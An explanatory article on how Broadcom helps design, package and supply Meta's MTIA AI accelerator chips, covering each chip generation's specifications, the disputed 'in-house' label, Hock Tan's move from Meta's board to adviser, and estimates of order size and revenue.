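# Broadcom's role in designing and supplying Meta's MTIA accelerators

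## How a custom AI chip is made, and which parts Broadcom handles

The Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) is a family of AI chips that Meta develops for its own data centres. Meta works on them with Broadcom, a Californian semiconductor and software company, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the silicon. Meta announced the first MTIA chip in May 2023. In April 2026, Meta and Broadcom announced that they would develop several more generations together under an agreement that runs to 2029.

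A chip like this, designed for one purpose or one customer, is generally called an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC). Broadcom uses the term XPU for an AI chip it builds for a single customer. The usual alternative is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia and AMD sell to many different customers.

Meta and Broadcom both use the word "co-develop" for their work on MTIA. Making a chip involves around ten separable jobs, and "develop" could cover almost any of them, so the word doesn't make clear which ones Broadcom does.

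### Why Meta wants a chip of its own

A GPU has to suit many kinds of buyers. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) argues that GPU makers design for the hardest job, training large generative models, and that buyers then use the same chips less cost-effectively for other work. A company that knows what its chips will run can leave out unneeded features and use that chip area for the ones its workloads rely on.

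Custom chips are less flexible than general-purpose ones. Designers have to guess the workload, often two years before the hardware reaches production. If they guess wrong, the company is left with many chips suited to work it no longer does. Design also costs a lot before the first chip exists, so a custom chip makes sense only at large volume. Meta has that volume, and reports using hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips for posts and advertisements in its apps (Meta, 2026).

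Those chips mostly do *inference*, which means running a model that has already been trained. Meta runs two main kinds of model. Ranking and recommendation models choose which posts and ads each user sees, and they dominated Meta's AI computing before generative AI became popular. Generative models produce content such as text and images.

The two kinds place different demands on hardware. A language model has to read its stored parameters from memory again for each new word it produces, so memory speed tends to limit how fast it runs. Meta calls the bandwidth of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package, the most important factor in generative inference. Earlier MTIA chips, which Meta built for recommendation, did without HBM. According to *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025), savings in computation let MTIA use LPDDR,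 a cheaper memory common in phones, which illustrates a benefit of customisation. Chips from the MTIA 300 onward carry HBM, and Broadcom sells technology for connecting HBM to a processor, which suggests why Broadcom matters more to the newer chips.

How much money all this saves is harder to say. Meta calls MTIA much more cost-efficient than general-use chips for its intended purposes. Patel and Wong (2023), in *Meta Custom Silicon*, an article for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, were less impressed with the first generation. They concluded that Meta had compared it with an old generation of Nvidia GPUs, and that against newer ones it lost on performance per watt in most workloads. (The MTIA chip was itself about two years old by then.)

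### From architecture to tape-out

The first step is designing the **architecture**, which determines what units the chip contains and how data move between them. Meta does this for MTIA, and of all the steps, this is the one most safely credited to Meta. The core of the chip is a grid of small, near-identical processing elements. In the recent generations, each element has two processor cores, a unit for the matrix multiplication that makes up most of an AI model's arithmetic, and a unit that moves data in and out of local memory. Meta's engineers have published research papers on the first two generations. Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026), in *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*, also for SemiAnalysis, treat the architecture as Meta's work. Broadcom's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to the US securities regulator, describes ASICs as products the company builds to each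 customer's specifications.

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, has at least some input into what Meta builds next. He sat on Meta's board for two years, and Meta said in its April 2026 announcement that he would leave the board and advise the company on its custom chip roadmap instead.

In **front-end design**, engineers turn the architecture into code that specifies what each block of circuitry does, then simulate it to find mistakes. Meta said Broadcom would work with it on chip design, advanced packaging and networking, but did not break down "chip design" any further. Meta probably writes most of the logic for the processing elements, since it defined them and also writes the compilers that translate AI models into instructions for them. This is an inference that neither company's April statement confirms.

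No company designs every circuit in a chip from scratch, so a chip also contains **licensed blocks**. The processor cores in the first MTIA came from Andes, a firm that licenses such cores, and Patel and Wong note that the licensor gave no help with the later, physical stage of design. Broadcom also supplies its own blocks, the best known of which are its SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser) circuits. These combine the many slow signals inside a chip into a few very fast ones that can leave it, and separate them again at the other end. In StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of a Broadcom earnings call, Tan lists the company's strengths as SerDes, links between chips, the integration of HBM and of SRAM (fast memory on the chip itself), and packaging. This was a sales pitch about Google's chips, meant to explain why Google would stay a customer, but Meta says its own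 partnership is based on the same product line, Broadcom's XPU platform.

Broadcom describes its custom silicon platform as a way to integrate logic, HBM, SerDes, processor cores and other ready-made blocks through advanced packaging. In practice, the platform seems to be a set of proven parts and methods used around the customer's own logic. This is consistent with Broadcom's April press release, quoted by Manufacturing Dive, which says the platform lets the two companies "tightly couple logic, memory, and high-speed I/O" (I/O is the traffic on and off the chip). SiliconANGLE (2026) described the new MTIA chips as based on Broadcom's technology, which seems fair for the parts surrounding the central grid of processing elements but too strong for the grid itself.

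**Back-end design** turns the logic into a physical layout that a factory can make. Engineers place billions of transistors, route the wires between them, and check that signals arrive on time and that no region overheats or runs short of power. Companies that order custom chips commonly leave this work to a partner. For MTIA that partner is very likely Broadcom, though Meta's announcement does not list back-end design separately. The best outside evidence is indirect. Ma and colleagues report that buying the chip startup Rivos gave Meta the ability to bypass partners like Broadcom and manage the manufacturing and testing of its chips itself, an arrangement the industry calls customer-owned tooling. This suggests that Broadcom was handling those steps.

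When the layout is complete, the designers send it to the factory for a first production run, a step called **tape-out**. An error found afterwards can mean a corrected layout, another run and months of delay, so a partner with a record of getting designs right the first time is worth paying for. On the earnings call, Tan claimed such a record for the chips Broadcom develops with Google.

### From wafer to rack

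TSMC makes the **wafers**, the silicon discs that carry many copies of the chip. According to Patel and Wong, TSMC made the first MTIA on its 7-nanometre process. StorageReview names TSMC as the manufacturer of the current generations, and IEEE ComSoc (2026), drawing on a Reuters report, says it also makes an MTIA chip code-named Iris.

Broadcom outsources most of its own wafer production to foundries, including TSMC. (It calls this "front-end" manufacturing, which is unrelated to front-end design.) Tan told investors that Broadcom would be "delivering" three generations of MTIA accelerators to Meta, and he described chips Broadcom sells to other customers in the same terms. Broadcom therefore appears to order the wafers itself and sell Meta finished chips, rather than help with an order that Meta places. This is an inference from how Broadcom talks about its sales, and the contract might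 be more complicated.

The **memory** comes from specialist makers. IEEE ComSoc lists Samsung as a memory supplier for Iris but doesn't specify that the memory is HBM. Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, said on the same earnings call that the growing memory content of XPUs was diluting the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products. That makes sense if Broadcom buys the memory and resells it inside the finished chip at a thin markup. She was talking about XPUs in general, so it is an inference that Broadcom does this for MTIA.

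HBM is useful only if it sits very close to the processor, with thousands of fine connections between them. **Advanced packaging** provides those connections. The common form, called 2.5D, places the pieces side by side on a thin base of silicon or similar material that carries the wiring. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. The first MTIA chip had no HBM and did not need advanced packaging. Amkor, a contractor, packaged it. The MTIA 300, by contrast, combines several HBM stacks with one compute chiplet and two network chiplets, which are small pieces of silicon that each do one part of the chip's job.

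Meta names packaging as one of Broadcom's three areas, and it is the one where Broadcom has published the most about its technology. Broadcom (2024) introduced a method called 3.5D, which bonds stacked pieces of silicon face to face and then sets the stacks beside HBM on a 2.5D base. One package can hold more than 6,000 square millimetres of silicon and up to 12 HBM stacks. By Broadcom's figures, face-to-face bonding allows seven times as many signals between the stacked pieces as the older face-to-back arrangement, and the links use a tenth of the power of links between pieces that lie side by side. Broadcom still depends on TSMC, since its lead design used TSMC's manufacturing processes and CoWoS, while Broadcom adds circuit blocks and a proprietary procedure for designing the stack.

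MTIA may use the 3.5D method. When Broadcom (2026) shipped the first 2-nanometre 3.5D chip, it named Fujitsu as the customer and promised XPUs for others from the second half of 2026, without naming Meta. Tan expected production shipments of an MTIA chip in roughly August to October 2026, which fits that schedule but is weak evidence that MTIA uses the method.

**Testing** includes checking every manufactured chip for defects and trying out each new design before deployment. Bad chips are discarded, but Meta's design includes spare processing elements so that a chip with a few defects can still be used. Broadcom gives most of its assembly and test work to contractors, including TSMC, Amkor and Advanced Semiconductor Engineering. It does not break this work down by product, so it is unknown which of them handles MTIA. Meta tests new designs itself, and by March 2026 it had finished testing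 the MTIA 400 in its own labs.

The last stage covers the **racks and the network**. Meta presents the rack as part of its own system design. In it, 72 of the newer chips connect through a shared set of switches and work as one large machine. Meta says it will use Broadcom's Ethernet technology, the standard way to link computers in a data centre, for traffic across its wider clusters. Broadcom (2026) sells nearly everything this could involve, including switch chips that handle 102.4 terabits per second, network cards, optical parts, and switches for PCIe, the standard connection between components inside a server. Neither company's April announcement lists the parts in the MTIA racks.

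Broadcom supplies parts for Meta's servers even when it does not design the accelerator. In the server for the first MTIA chip, a Broadcom PCIe switch connected the twelve accelerators to the main processors. Ma and colleagues count four such switches in the server that Meta built around Nvidia's H100 GPUs.

Since the MTIA 300, part of the networking hardware has moved inside the package, onto the network chiplets. Broadcom would be a natural designer for these chiplets because it sells both network controllers and SerDes. Meta describes the chiplets in some detail but does not say who designed them.

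### What "in-house" can mean

Press accounts routinely call MTIA an in-house chip. Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026) does, and Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference* uses the phrase in a sentence that also mentions the partnership with Broadcom. The argument over the phrase began with a different Meta chip.

The Meta Scalable Video Processor (MSVP) converts uploaded videos into the formats and resolutions that different phones and connections need. Facebook alone had more than 4 billion video views a day. A Meta executive told CNBC that "nothing commercially available" could do the work as efficiently as Meta wanted, according to ETCentric's *Meta In-House Chip Designs Include Processing for AI, Video*. On 18 May 2023, Meta's *MSVP* (2023) described the chip as the company's "first in-house-developed ASIC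 solution". A day later, Patel and Wong wrote that this "is not true" and reported that Broadcom had co-designed both the chip and its unannounced successor.

Patel and Wong did not say how they knew. *Efficient video processing at scale using MSVP* (2023), published by Meta's engineers that October, gives a more detailed account of the design. It describes their own work on the encoder, the unit that resizes video and the unit that measures picture quality. It also says that Meta bought the decoder off the shelf because the schedule was tight and a decoder is very laborious to verify. So by Meta's own account, at least one major block of the "in-house" chip came from outside, whatever Broadcom's role was. The acknowledgements thank only Meta teams, but that isn't much evidence against Patel and Wong, since they also leave out the factory that made the wafers.

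The two accounts are compatible if Meta's engineers designed the video logic and Broadcom helped turn it into a chip. In that case, "in-house" accurately described the video logic, which Meta's engineers wrote about, but was misleading about the chip as a whole.

Broadcom's role in MTIA is less disputed because Meta now acknowledges it. In March 2026, Meta described the chips as both "homegrown" and "developed in close partnership with Broadcom" in a single sentence. "Homegrown" can reasonably mean that Meta sets the architecture, writes the software and runs the chips in its own data centres, but Meta doesn't turn the architecture into a working chip by itself. IEEE ComSoc writes that Meta will design Iris in-house, then a paragraph later lists "Broadcom design" as a link in the supply chain. These statements can both be true if "design" means the architecture in one and preparing the chip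 for manufacture in the other. Patel and Wong call Meta's AI chip programme "semi-custom", which is probably more accurate than "homegrown".

Bloomberg reports that Meta wants its own chips partly to reduce its reliance on outside chipmakers. Each MTIA chip that replaces a GPU makes Meta less reliant on the GPU's maker, but Meta still has to get the MTIA chip through Broadcom.

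## The MTIA generations and Broadcom's part in each

Meta has described six generations of MTIA. The first two are chips for recommendation models, which Meta called MTIA 1 and MTIA 2i and later renamed MTIA 100 and MTIA 200, though its engineers still write "MTIA 2i" in their papers. The other four, the MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500, are on the roadmap Meta published in March 2026. According to Bloomberg, Iris is the code name for the MTIA 400, Arke for the MTIA 450 and Astrid for the MTIA 500.

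In the table below, the specifications of the first two chips come from Coburn, Tang and colleagues' *Meta’s Second Generation AI Chip* (2025), which Meta's engineers presented at the computer architecture conference ISCA. Most of the others are Meta's figures, as printed by Tom's Hardware. The MTIA 300's manufacturing process and the type of HBM come from ServeTheHome's *Meta’s MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live report on a talk by Meta. "Compute" is the peak number of 8-bit operations per second, in trillions. The first two chips do 8-bit arithmetic on whole numbers and the later ones on floating-point numbers, so comparisons between the two groups are rough.

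| Chip | Process | Compute | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Main workload | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 100 | 7 nm | 102 | LPDDR5, 32–64 GB | 0.18 TB/s | 35 W | Recommendation inference | Never in wide use |
| MTIA 200 (2i) | 5 nm | 354 | LPDDR5, 64–128 GB | 0.20 TB/s | 85 W | Recommendation inference | In production use |
| MTIA 300 | 3 nm compute, 5 nm I/O | 1,200 | HBM3e, 216 GB | 6.1 TB/s | 800 W | Recommendation training | In production use |
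| MTIA 400 (Iris) | Unconfirmed | 6,000 | HBM3e, 288 GB | 9.2 TB/s | 1,200 W | Recommendation and generative AI | Manufacturing planned from September 2026 |
| MTIA 450 (Arke) | Unconfirmed | 7,000 | HBM, 288 GB | 18.4 TB/s | 1,400 W | Generative inference | In testing in September 2026; mass deployment due early 2027 |
| MTIA 500 (Astrid) | Unconfirmed | 10,000 | HBM, 384–512 GB | 27.6 TB/s | 1,700 W | Generative inference | Mass deployment due later in 2027 |

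### The two recommendation chips

Meta (2023) dates the design of the first chip to 2020. Patel and Wong date the production of the chips shown in Meta's announcement video to August 2021, based on their markings. Joshi writes in *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders*, an article for the analysis firm TechInsights, that Meta planned a full rollout in 2022 but found the chip less viable by then and decided against using it widely. Coburn and colleagues call the chip "experimental".

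MTIA 2i was the first generation used at large scale. It has more than three times the peak compute of its predecessor on a die only about 13% larger. It was still in use in 2026, when *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan et al., 2026) described code from a new compiler running on it across about 60 types of production model.

Both chips pair LPDDR with a large pool of SRAM. In MTIA 2i, the SRAM holds 256 MB and is 13 times as fast as the LPDDR. This pairing suits recommendation models because they reuse much of the same data. After careful tuning, Meta's engineers found that the SRAM already held over 95% of the data for the dense part of a model, which does most of the arithmetic, and 40–60% of the data for lookups in the model's large tables.

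LPDDR has no built-in error correction, and Meta had hoped to do without any. But 24% of an initial sample of 1,700 servers showed memory errors, so Meta turned on error correction in the chip's memory controller, which lowered throughput by 10–15%.

### What MTIA 2i saved

Coburn and colleagues report that MTIA 2i cut total cost of ownership (roughly, the cost of buying and running the hardware) by an average of 44% compared with GPUs across the models Meta had launched on the chip. That figure includes the penalty for error correction.

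To test whether MTIA 2i could replace GPUs, the engineers prepared the same trained model for both and split live user traffic between them in the same data-centre regions. They compared advertising revenue, response times, error rates and prediction accuracy. A server with 24 MTIA 2i chips did about as much work as one with eight GPUs.

The paper also gives results for nine production models. Performance per unit of cost was 1.33 to 2.1 times the GPU figure, but performance per watt was only 0.8 to 1.21 times. Four of the nine models did worse per watt than on the GPU, and the average across all nine almost exactly matched the GPU figure.

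That makes the result easier to reconcile with Patel and Wong's harsher judgement of the first chip, which was about performance per watt. Even the much-improved second chip, MTIA 2i, only matched GPUs on that measure, and its advantage was in cost. Coburn and colleagues say an in-house chip can beat GPUs more easily on cost than on power use, because GPU makers have spent much longer reducing power use.

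The 44% figure has serious limits. Coburn and colleagues do not name the GPU they used as a baseline, so it could be an old one, as Patel and Wong concluded about the baseline for the first chip. The average also leaves out models that run poorly on MTIA 2i, since Meta can keep those on GPUs. Tuning also makes a big difference. One of Meta's five most important recommendation models began at half the GPU's performance per unit of cost, and reached 1.8 times the GPU's only after eight months of work on the model and its software. The paper does not break down the costs, so it is unclear whether they include Meta's spending on chip design or its payments to a partner such as Broadcom.

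### Why the later chips use HBM

A large language model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, are far too large for SRAM, so the chip has to read them from main memory for each token (a word or part of a word).

Coburn and colleagues tested MTIA 2i on Llama 2 7B, a small Meta language model with about 7 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, that is 14 GB. Dividing 14 GB by a chip's memory bandwidth gives the shortest possible time per token when one chip serves one user:

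- **MTIA 200:** 14 GB ÷ 204.8 GB/s ≈ 68 milliseconds
- **MTIA 300:** 14 GB ÷ 6,100 GB/s ≈ 2.3 milliseconds
- **MTIA 400:** 14 GB ÷ 9,200 GB/s ≈ 1.5 milliseconds
- **MTIA 450:** 14 GB ÷ 18,400 GB/s ≈ 0.8 milliseconds
- **MTIA 500:** 14 GB ÷ 27,600 GB/s ≈ 0.5 milliseconds

Meta's limit was 60 milliseconds per token. On these assumptions, MTIA 2i would miss it even if the arithmetic took no time, and the chip did miss it in Meta's tests. It met the separate limit for the first token. At that stage, the chip processes the whole prompt together, so it uses each weight it reads for many tokens.

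This simplified calculation ignores the data a model stores about the conversation so far, which the chip also has to read. Coburn and colleagues don't give the precision of the weights in their test, and one-byte weights would halve all of these times. When the chip serves many users at once, it generates more tokens for each read of the weights, but no single user gets a token sooner.

The MTIA 300, the first in the family with HBM, has about 30 times the memory bandwidth of MTIA 2i. Meta designed it to train recommendation models, which, like language models, need a lot of memory bandwidth, and then developed it into its later generative AI chips.

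In those later chips, Meta improved memory more than compute. From the MTIA 400 to the MTIA 500, memory bandwidth triples while 8-bit compute rises by two-thirds. Meta advertises a 25-fold increase in compute from the MTIA 300 to the MTIA 500, but this compares 8-bit arithmetic on the older chip with 4-bit arithmetic on the newer one. At 8 bits on both, the increase is about eightfold.

### The network inside the MTIA 300

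Training a recommendation model requires a lot of communication between chips. The model's lookup tables can hold over 99% of its parameters, according to *MTIA 300*, a post on Meta's engineering blog (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026). Meta spreads the training across hundreds of accelerators, which have to keep exchanging data and adding up each other's partial results.

In a typical GPU server, this traffic crosses a PCIe connection to a separate network card. The GPU also uses some of its own computing units to manage the exchange, which slows training. The MTIA 300 instead has two network chiplets, each with six network controllers that run at 800 gigabits per second, for a combined 1.2 TB/s. It also has 16 small processors, called message engines, that organise the transfers and do the adding up, so the main grid of processing elements can keep calculating.

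*HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026) reports transfers of up to 940 GB/s between chips in a rack. Calculations running at the same time slowed by less than 0.5%.

Meta can connect each of the twelve controllers either to chips in the same rack or to the network between racks, so it can change the balance later by rewiring the network, without a new chip. Bland and colleagues describe an initial set-up with eight controllers for the rack, two for the network between racks and two in reserve. Krishnamurthy and Bland give speeds that would need all twelve, so Meta may already be using the two in reserve.

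The MTIA 300's cost advantage over GPUs is less clear than MTIA 2i's. According to ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips talk, Meta said the chip matched GPUs at a competitive total cost, a weaker claim than the 44% saving for MTIA 2i.

### One rack for three generations

The MTIA 400 has two compute chiplets where the MTIA 300 has one, and a further chiplet that handles the connection to the server's main processor. It is the first of three generations that share a chassis, rack and network, so Meta can put a newer generation in the same physical space without redesigning everything around it. Each tray holds four accelerators, and 72 accelerators form a tightly connected group, up from 16 for the MTIA 300. Wccftech's *Meta ‘Sprays Out’ Four MTIA AI Chips in Two Years* lists the same network speeds from the MTIA 400 through the MTIA 500, with 1.2 TB/s per chip inside the group and 100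 GB/s outside it.

Some sites that can power and cool a rack of 72 MTIA 400 chips may struggle with a rack of 72 MTIA 500 chips. At rated power, the 400 chips draw about 86 kilowatts and the 500 chips about 122 kilowatts, not counting anything else in the rack.

Meta uses the same modular approach inside the package, where it can replace one chiplet and keep the others. Meta says this lets it ship a new chip roughly every six months. Each chip still takes about two years, so Meta has to build several generations in parallel to keep that schedule. Yee Jiun Song, Meta's vice president of engineering, told Bloomberg that his team is doing this.

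So far the schedule seems to be holding. Paul, Cherney and Nellis report in *Meta to put AI chip into production in September*, a Reuters article, that an internal Meta memo from July 2026 put the start of Iris manufacturing in September, after six weeks of testing that found no major problems. In mid-September, The News International reported in *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026) that Meta was testing Arke.

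### Broadcom's part, chip by chip

Meta acknowledged Broadcom in March 2026 for the MTIA family as a whole, but has not specified what Broadcom did on each generation. The most specific claims come from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, via the market research firm TrendForce, and their numbering differs from Meta's.

The newspaper's "MTIA-2" is almost certainly the MTIA 300, because it is a 3-nanometre chip with advanced packaging, while Meta's second generation is a 5-nanometre chip without HBM. "MTIA-3" is probably the MTIA 400, since the newspaper describes an extra chiplet and a debut in the second half of 2026. The table below assumes both matches.

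| Chip | Evidence about Broadcom and other design partners |
|---|---|
| MTIA 100 | No design partner publicly confirmed |
| MTIA 200 (2i) | No design partner publicly confirmed; TrendForce says Meta co-developed an "MTIA v2" with Broadcom, which could be this chip or the MTIA 300 |
| MTIA 300 | Commercial Times: Broadcom provided design services for the compute and I/O parts |
| MTIA 400 (Iris) | Reuters: Broadcom is helping to design it. Commercial Times: another firm, GUC, handles packaging and wafer processing |
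| MTIA 450 (Arke) | Meta's general statement about Broadcom; an earlier report named MediaTek |
| MTIA 500 (Astrid) | Meta's general statement about Broadcom |

Patel and Wong discuss Meta's design partners for the first chip in a section that only paying subscribers can read. Their publicly available statement about Broadcom and Meta's video chip doesn't show who worked on the AI chip.

The evidence is better for the MTIA 300. If the Commercial Times report is right, Broadcom worked on the network chiplets as well as the compute chiplet. But "design services" could mean only the physical layout, with Meta's engineers writing the logic. Bland and colleagues call the network controllers "custom" but don't say who made them.

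The claim about the MTIA 400 is harder to fit with the rest, because the reported role of GUC, a chip design company affiliated with TSMC, overlaps with work that Broadcom appears to do. Hock Tan told investors to expect MTIA shipments from Broadcom at about the time Iris was due to enter manufacturing. Tan's version deserves more weight because he spoke on the record and the GUC report is second-hand, but both firms may have a share of the work.

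### Which chip is the 2-nanometre one

Broadcom's April 2026 press release about the Meta agreement mentions a 2-nanometre AI accelerator, but the public evidence does not establish which MTIA chip this is. It cannot be the MTIA 300, whose compute chiplet uses a 3-nanometre process. It is unlikely to be the MTIA 400, because the Commercial Times report describes what seems to be that chip as a 3-nanometre design.

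The same newspaper, again relayed by TrendForce, expects Meta's first 2-nanometre accelerator to combine a compute chiplet designed by Broadcom with HBM4, the successor to HBM3e. The MTIA 450 is the earliest good candidate for this chip. It has the same memory capacity as the MTIA 400 but twice the bandwidth. If it also has eight memory stacks, each would have to run about twice as fast as the MTIA 400's HBM3e stacks, which suggests HBM4. A 2025 Wccftech report also described Arke, the chip now known as the MTIA 450, as a 2-nanometre design.

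There are two problems with this. Wccftech's report named the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek as Meta's partner for Arke, whereas Tom's Hardware says Meta developed all four newer chips with Broadcom. Meta may have changed partners, or Wccftech's report may have been wrong. The published specifications also don't fit a newer process well. The MTIA 450 has 17% more 8-bit compute than the MTIA 400 but needs 17% more power, so it is no more efficient by that measure, although faster memory could be using up some of the savings. The MTIA 500 delivers about 18% more 8-bit compute per watt than the MTIA 400, so it is also a plausible candidate. Broadcom could also have meant a later chip, since the agreement runs to 2029.

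## What Meta has ordered, when it is due and what it may be worth

On 14 April 2026, Meta committed to more than one gigawatt of MTIA chips, the first phase of a rollout it expects to reach several gigawatts. The agreement with Broadcom runs to 2029, according to the Reuters report *Hock Tan Leaves Meta Board As It Extends Custom AI Chips Deal*, which equates one gigawatt with the average power use of roughly 750,000 American homes.

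SiliconANGLE's *Meta doubles down on partnership with Broadcom on custom AI processors* (2026) explains that companies often give the size of AI hardware orders as the total electrical power needed to run the equipment. Meta's builders can use a figure in gigawatts to plan power and space, but it doesn't give the number of chips or the price, and Meta has published neither. Bloomberg's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026) calls the partnership "multibillion-dollar" and cites an unnamed source who expects the full rollout to be worth billions. These descriptions are very imprecise, since even a low estimate for the first gigawatt alone is about $10 billion.

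### Hock Tan's move from director to adviser

Meta (2024) announced in February 2024 that Tan would join its board, so the head of one of its suppliers would also oversee Meta on behalf of its shareholders. According to its *Proxy Statement* (2026), Meta paid Broadcom about $2.3 billion in 2025 for components and for services such as design, development and engineering. Meta doesn't break down the total, so it is unclear how much was for MTIA rather than other things, such as network switches.

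Tan also sat on Meta's audit and privacy committee, which reviews deals between Meta and companies connected to its directors. Under Meta's rules, a committee member with a stake in a deal must withdraw from the review, or a different committee must approve the deal. Meta's board considered the payments to Broadcom and still judged Tan independent.

Tan gave notice on 8 April, six days before the companies announced their agreement, that he would not stand for re-election to Meta's board, according to a filing by Meta (2026). Meta said he was leaving because of the scale of the expanded partnership. He was still on the audit committee when the deal became public. He retired from the board at the annual meeting on 27 May, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary* (2026).

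Tan's departure removes part of the conflict of interest, because he no longer votes on Meta's strategy or oversees the executives who decide how much to buy from Broadcom. But he now advises Meta on its custom chip roadmap and infrastructure investments, and Broadcom earns more if that roadmap relies heavily on Broadcom. The new role arguably brings him closer to the decisions that matter most to his company. Meta may well think his knowledge of the industry justifies the remaining conflict.

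Meta will probably also disclose less information. Its policy on related-party deals covers directors, nominees, executives, large shareholders and their families, but not advisers. Meta disclosed the $2.3 billion because Tan was a director, so the yearly figure is likely to disappear from its filings once he has been off the board long enough.

### The delivery dates

Most public information about the size and timing of Meta's order comes from Tan's earnings calls. In March 2026 he told investors that MTIA was "alive and well" and already shipping, rejecting analysts' reports that had cast doubt on it.

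In June he said Broadcom expected to deploy 3 gigawatts for Meta through the end of 2028, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Broadcom had received the first order, for 1 gigawatt of accelerators and networking together, and would start delivering it in the second half of 2027.

According to StatementDog's transcript, Tan said in September that he expected production shipments of an MTIA chip in Broadcom's fiscal fourth quarter, roughly August to October 2026. He also said Broadcom would deliver three generations by the end of 2027, and repeated the figure of 3 gigawatts through 2028.

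The first-gigawatt order may cover only later chips, which would explain why Broadcom was already shipping MTIA chips more than a year before the start of deliveries on that order. In that case, the chip shipping in March would be the MTIA 300, which Meta already had in production, and the chip due in the autumn would be the MTIA 400. The order would consist mainly of the MTIA 450 and 500. Tan's three generations would be the 400, 450 and 500, which matches Meta's own roadmap.

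This is an inference, and two details fit it badly:

- **The MTIA 450:** Meta plans mass deployment in early 2027, before deliveries on the gigawatt order begin. Either Meta ordered the first of these chips separately, or the schedule has slipped.
- **The MTIA 400:** Meta planned to start manufacturing in September 2026, and an advanced chip usually takes several months to go from blank wafer to finished package. Production shipments by October would therefore require an earlier start on some wafers. Alternatively, Tan may have been talking about more MTIA 300 chips.

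Tan described the autumn chip as "optimized for inference and recommendation at scale". Meta had used the same phrase in April for MTIA as a whole, so it doesn't help to identify the chip.

It is also unclear how firm the 3 gigawatts are. Meta has ordered 1 gigawatt. Tan said in September that Broadcom had "line of sight" to the total, a phrase executives use for demand they expect but have not necessarily booked. He didn't say whether the total includes chips delivered before the gigawatt order begins.

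The September call is Broadcom's latest. The company plans to report its next results on 9 December 2026, when Tan may say whether the autumn shipments took place.

### Meta's weight among Broadcom's customers

Broadcom has six XPU customers. The table shows what Tan said about each, mostly in September. The totals are sums of his yearly figures.

| Customer | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Total through 2028 |
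|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 GW | 5 GW | 10 GW | 16 GW |
| OpenAI | None given | 1.3 GW | Over 5 GW | Over 6.3 GW |
| Meta | Not split by year | Not split by year | Not split by year | 3 GW |
| Google | None given | None given | None given | Tens of billions of dollars a year, no figure in gigawatts |
| Two unnamed customers | None given | None given | None given | $6 billion of purchase orders by June 2026 |

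Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, added up the plans on the September call and got roughly 10 gigawatts for 2027 and 20 for 2028. Tan accepted the 30-gigawatt total as the demand from all six customers but expected somewhat less to be in place by then. Meta accounts for about a tenth of that demand.

Tan expects Anthropic to be Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027 and 2028, with OpenAI second in 2028. Google is probably ahead of Meta too, which would put Meta fourth. Meta is a safer customer than Anthropic and OpenAI in one respect, because it can pay for its own chips. Broadcom has worked with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to arrange financing for those two, and it may guarantee part of the equipment's resale value. Tan said the other four customers can fund themselves.

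AMD is also a large supplier to Meta. In February 2026, Meta agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of equipment based on AMD's processors over five years, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026). That is twice the amount Tan expects for MTIA, though over a longer period.

### How many chips that could be

Each accelerator needs power for itself and for its share of the host processors, network and cooling. The number of chips is therefore:

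**chips = total power ÷ (rated power of one chip × overhead factor)**

Neither company has published the overhead factor for MTIA, so this estimate is only an illustration. The MTIA 450 has a rated power of 1,400 watts. If the rest of the equipment adds half as much again, each chip accounts for 2,100 watts:

**1,000,000,000 W ÷ 2,100 W ≈ 476,000 chips**

Those chips would form about 6,600 of Meta's 72-accelerator groups. The next table shows how the number of chips per gigawatt varies with chip generation and overhead.

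| Chip | Overhead factor 1.3 | Overhead factor 1.5 | Overhead factor 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 400 (1,200 W) | 641,000 | 556,000 | 417,000 |
| MTIA 450 (1,400 W) | 549,000 | 476,000 | 357,000 |
| MTIA 500 (1,700 W) | 452,000 | 392,000 | 294,000 |

Three gigawatts corresponds to roughly 0.9 million to 1.9 million chips. The order is likely to mix generations, and the number of chips would be higher if the companies count only the power of the computing equipment and exclude cooling.

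The first gigawatt would be a large increase, even though Meta already reports using hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips. The older chips are far smaller. Half a million MTIA 200 chips, at 85 watts each, would draw about 43 megawatts before overhead, less than a twentieth of a gigawatt.

### What it could be worth to Broadcom

The revenue estimate multiplies gigawatts by Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt, but Broadcom's statements imply very different values for revenue per gigawatt.

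In June, Tan confirmed that Broadcom planned to ship about 10 gigawatts in 2027 and expected more than $100 billion of AI chip revenue that year, which implies at least $10 billion per gigawatt. In September, he raised the fiscal 2027 forecast to $115 billion and projected $230 billion for fiscal 2028. Rasgon divided these forecasts by his own gigawatt totals and got $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt.

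Tan seemed to accept this figure at first. When Rasgon contrasted it with a much higher one from a competitor, Tan replied that the gap proved his point that XPUs cost less than half as much as GPUs. But later in the call he put Broadcom's revenue at $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt. On the June call, an analyst remembered him using a third range, $15 billion to $20 billion.

| Revenue per gigawatt | First gigawatt | 3 gigawatts |
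|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (June forecast ÷ planned shipments) | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| $11.5 billion (September forecasts ÷ Rasgon's totals) | $11.5 billion | $34.5 billion |
| $15–20 billion (Tan's earlier range, as an analyst recalled it) | $15–20 billion | $45–60 billion |
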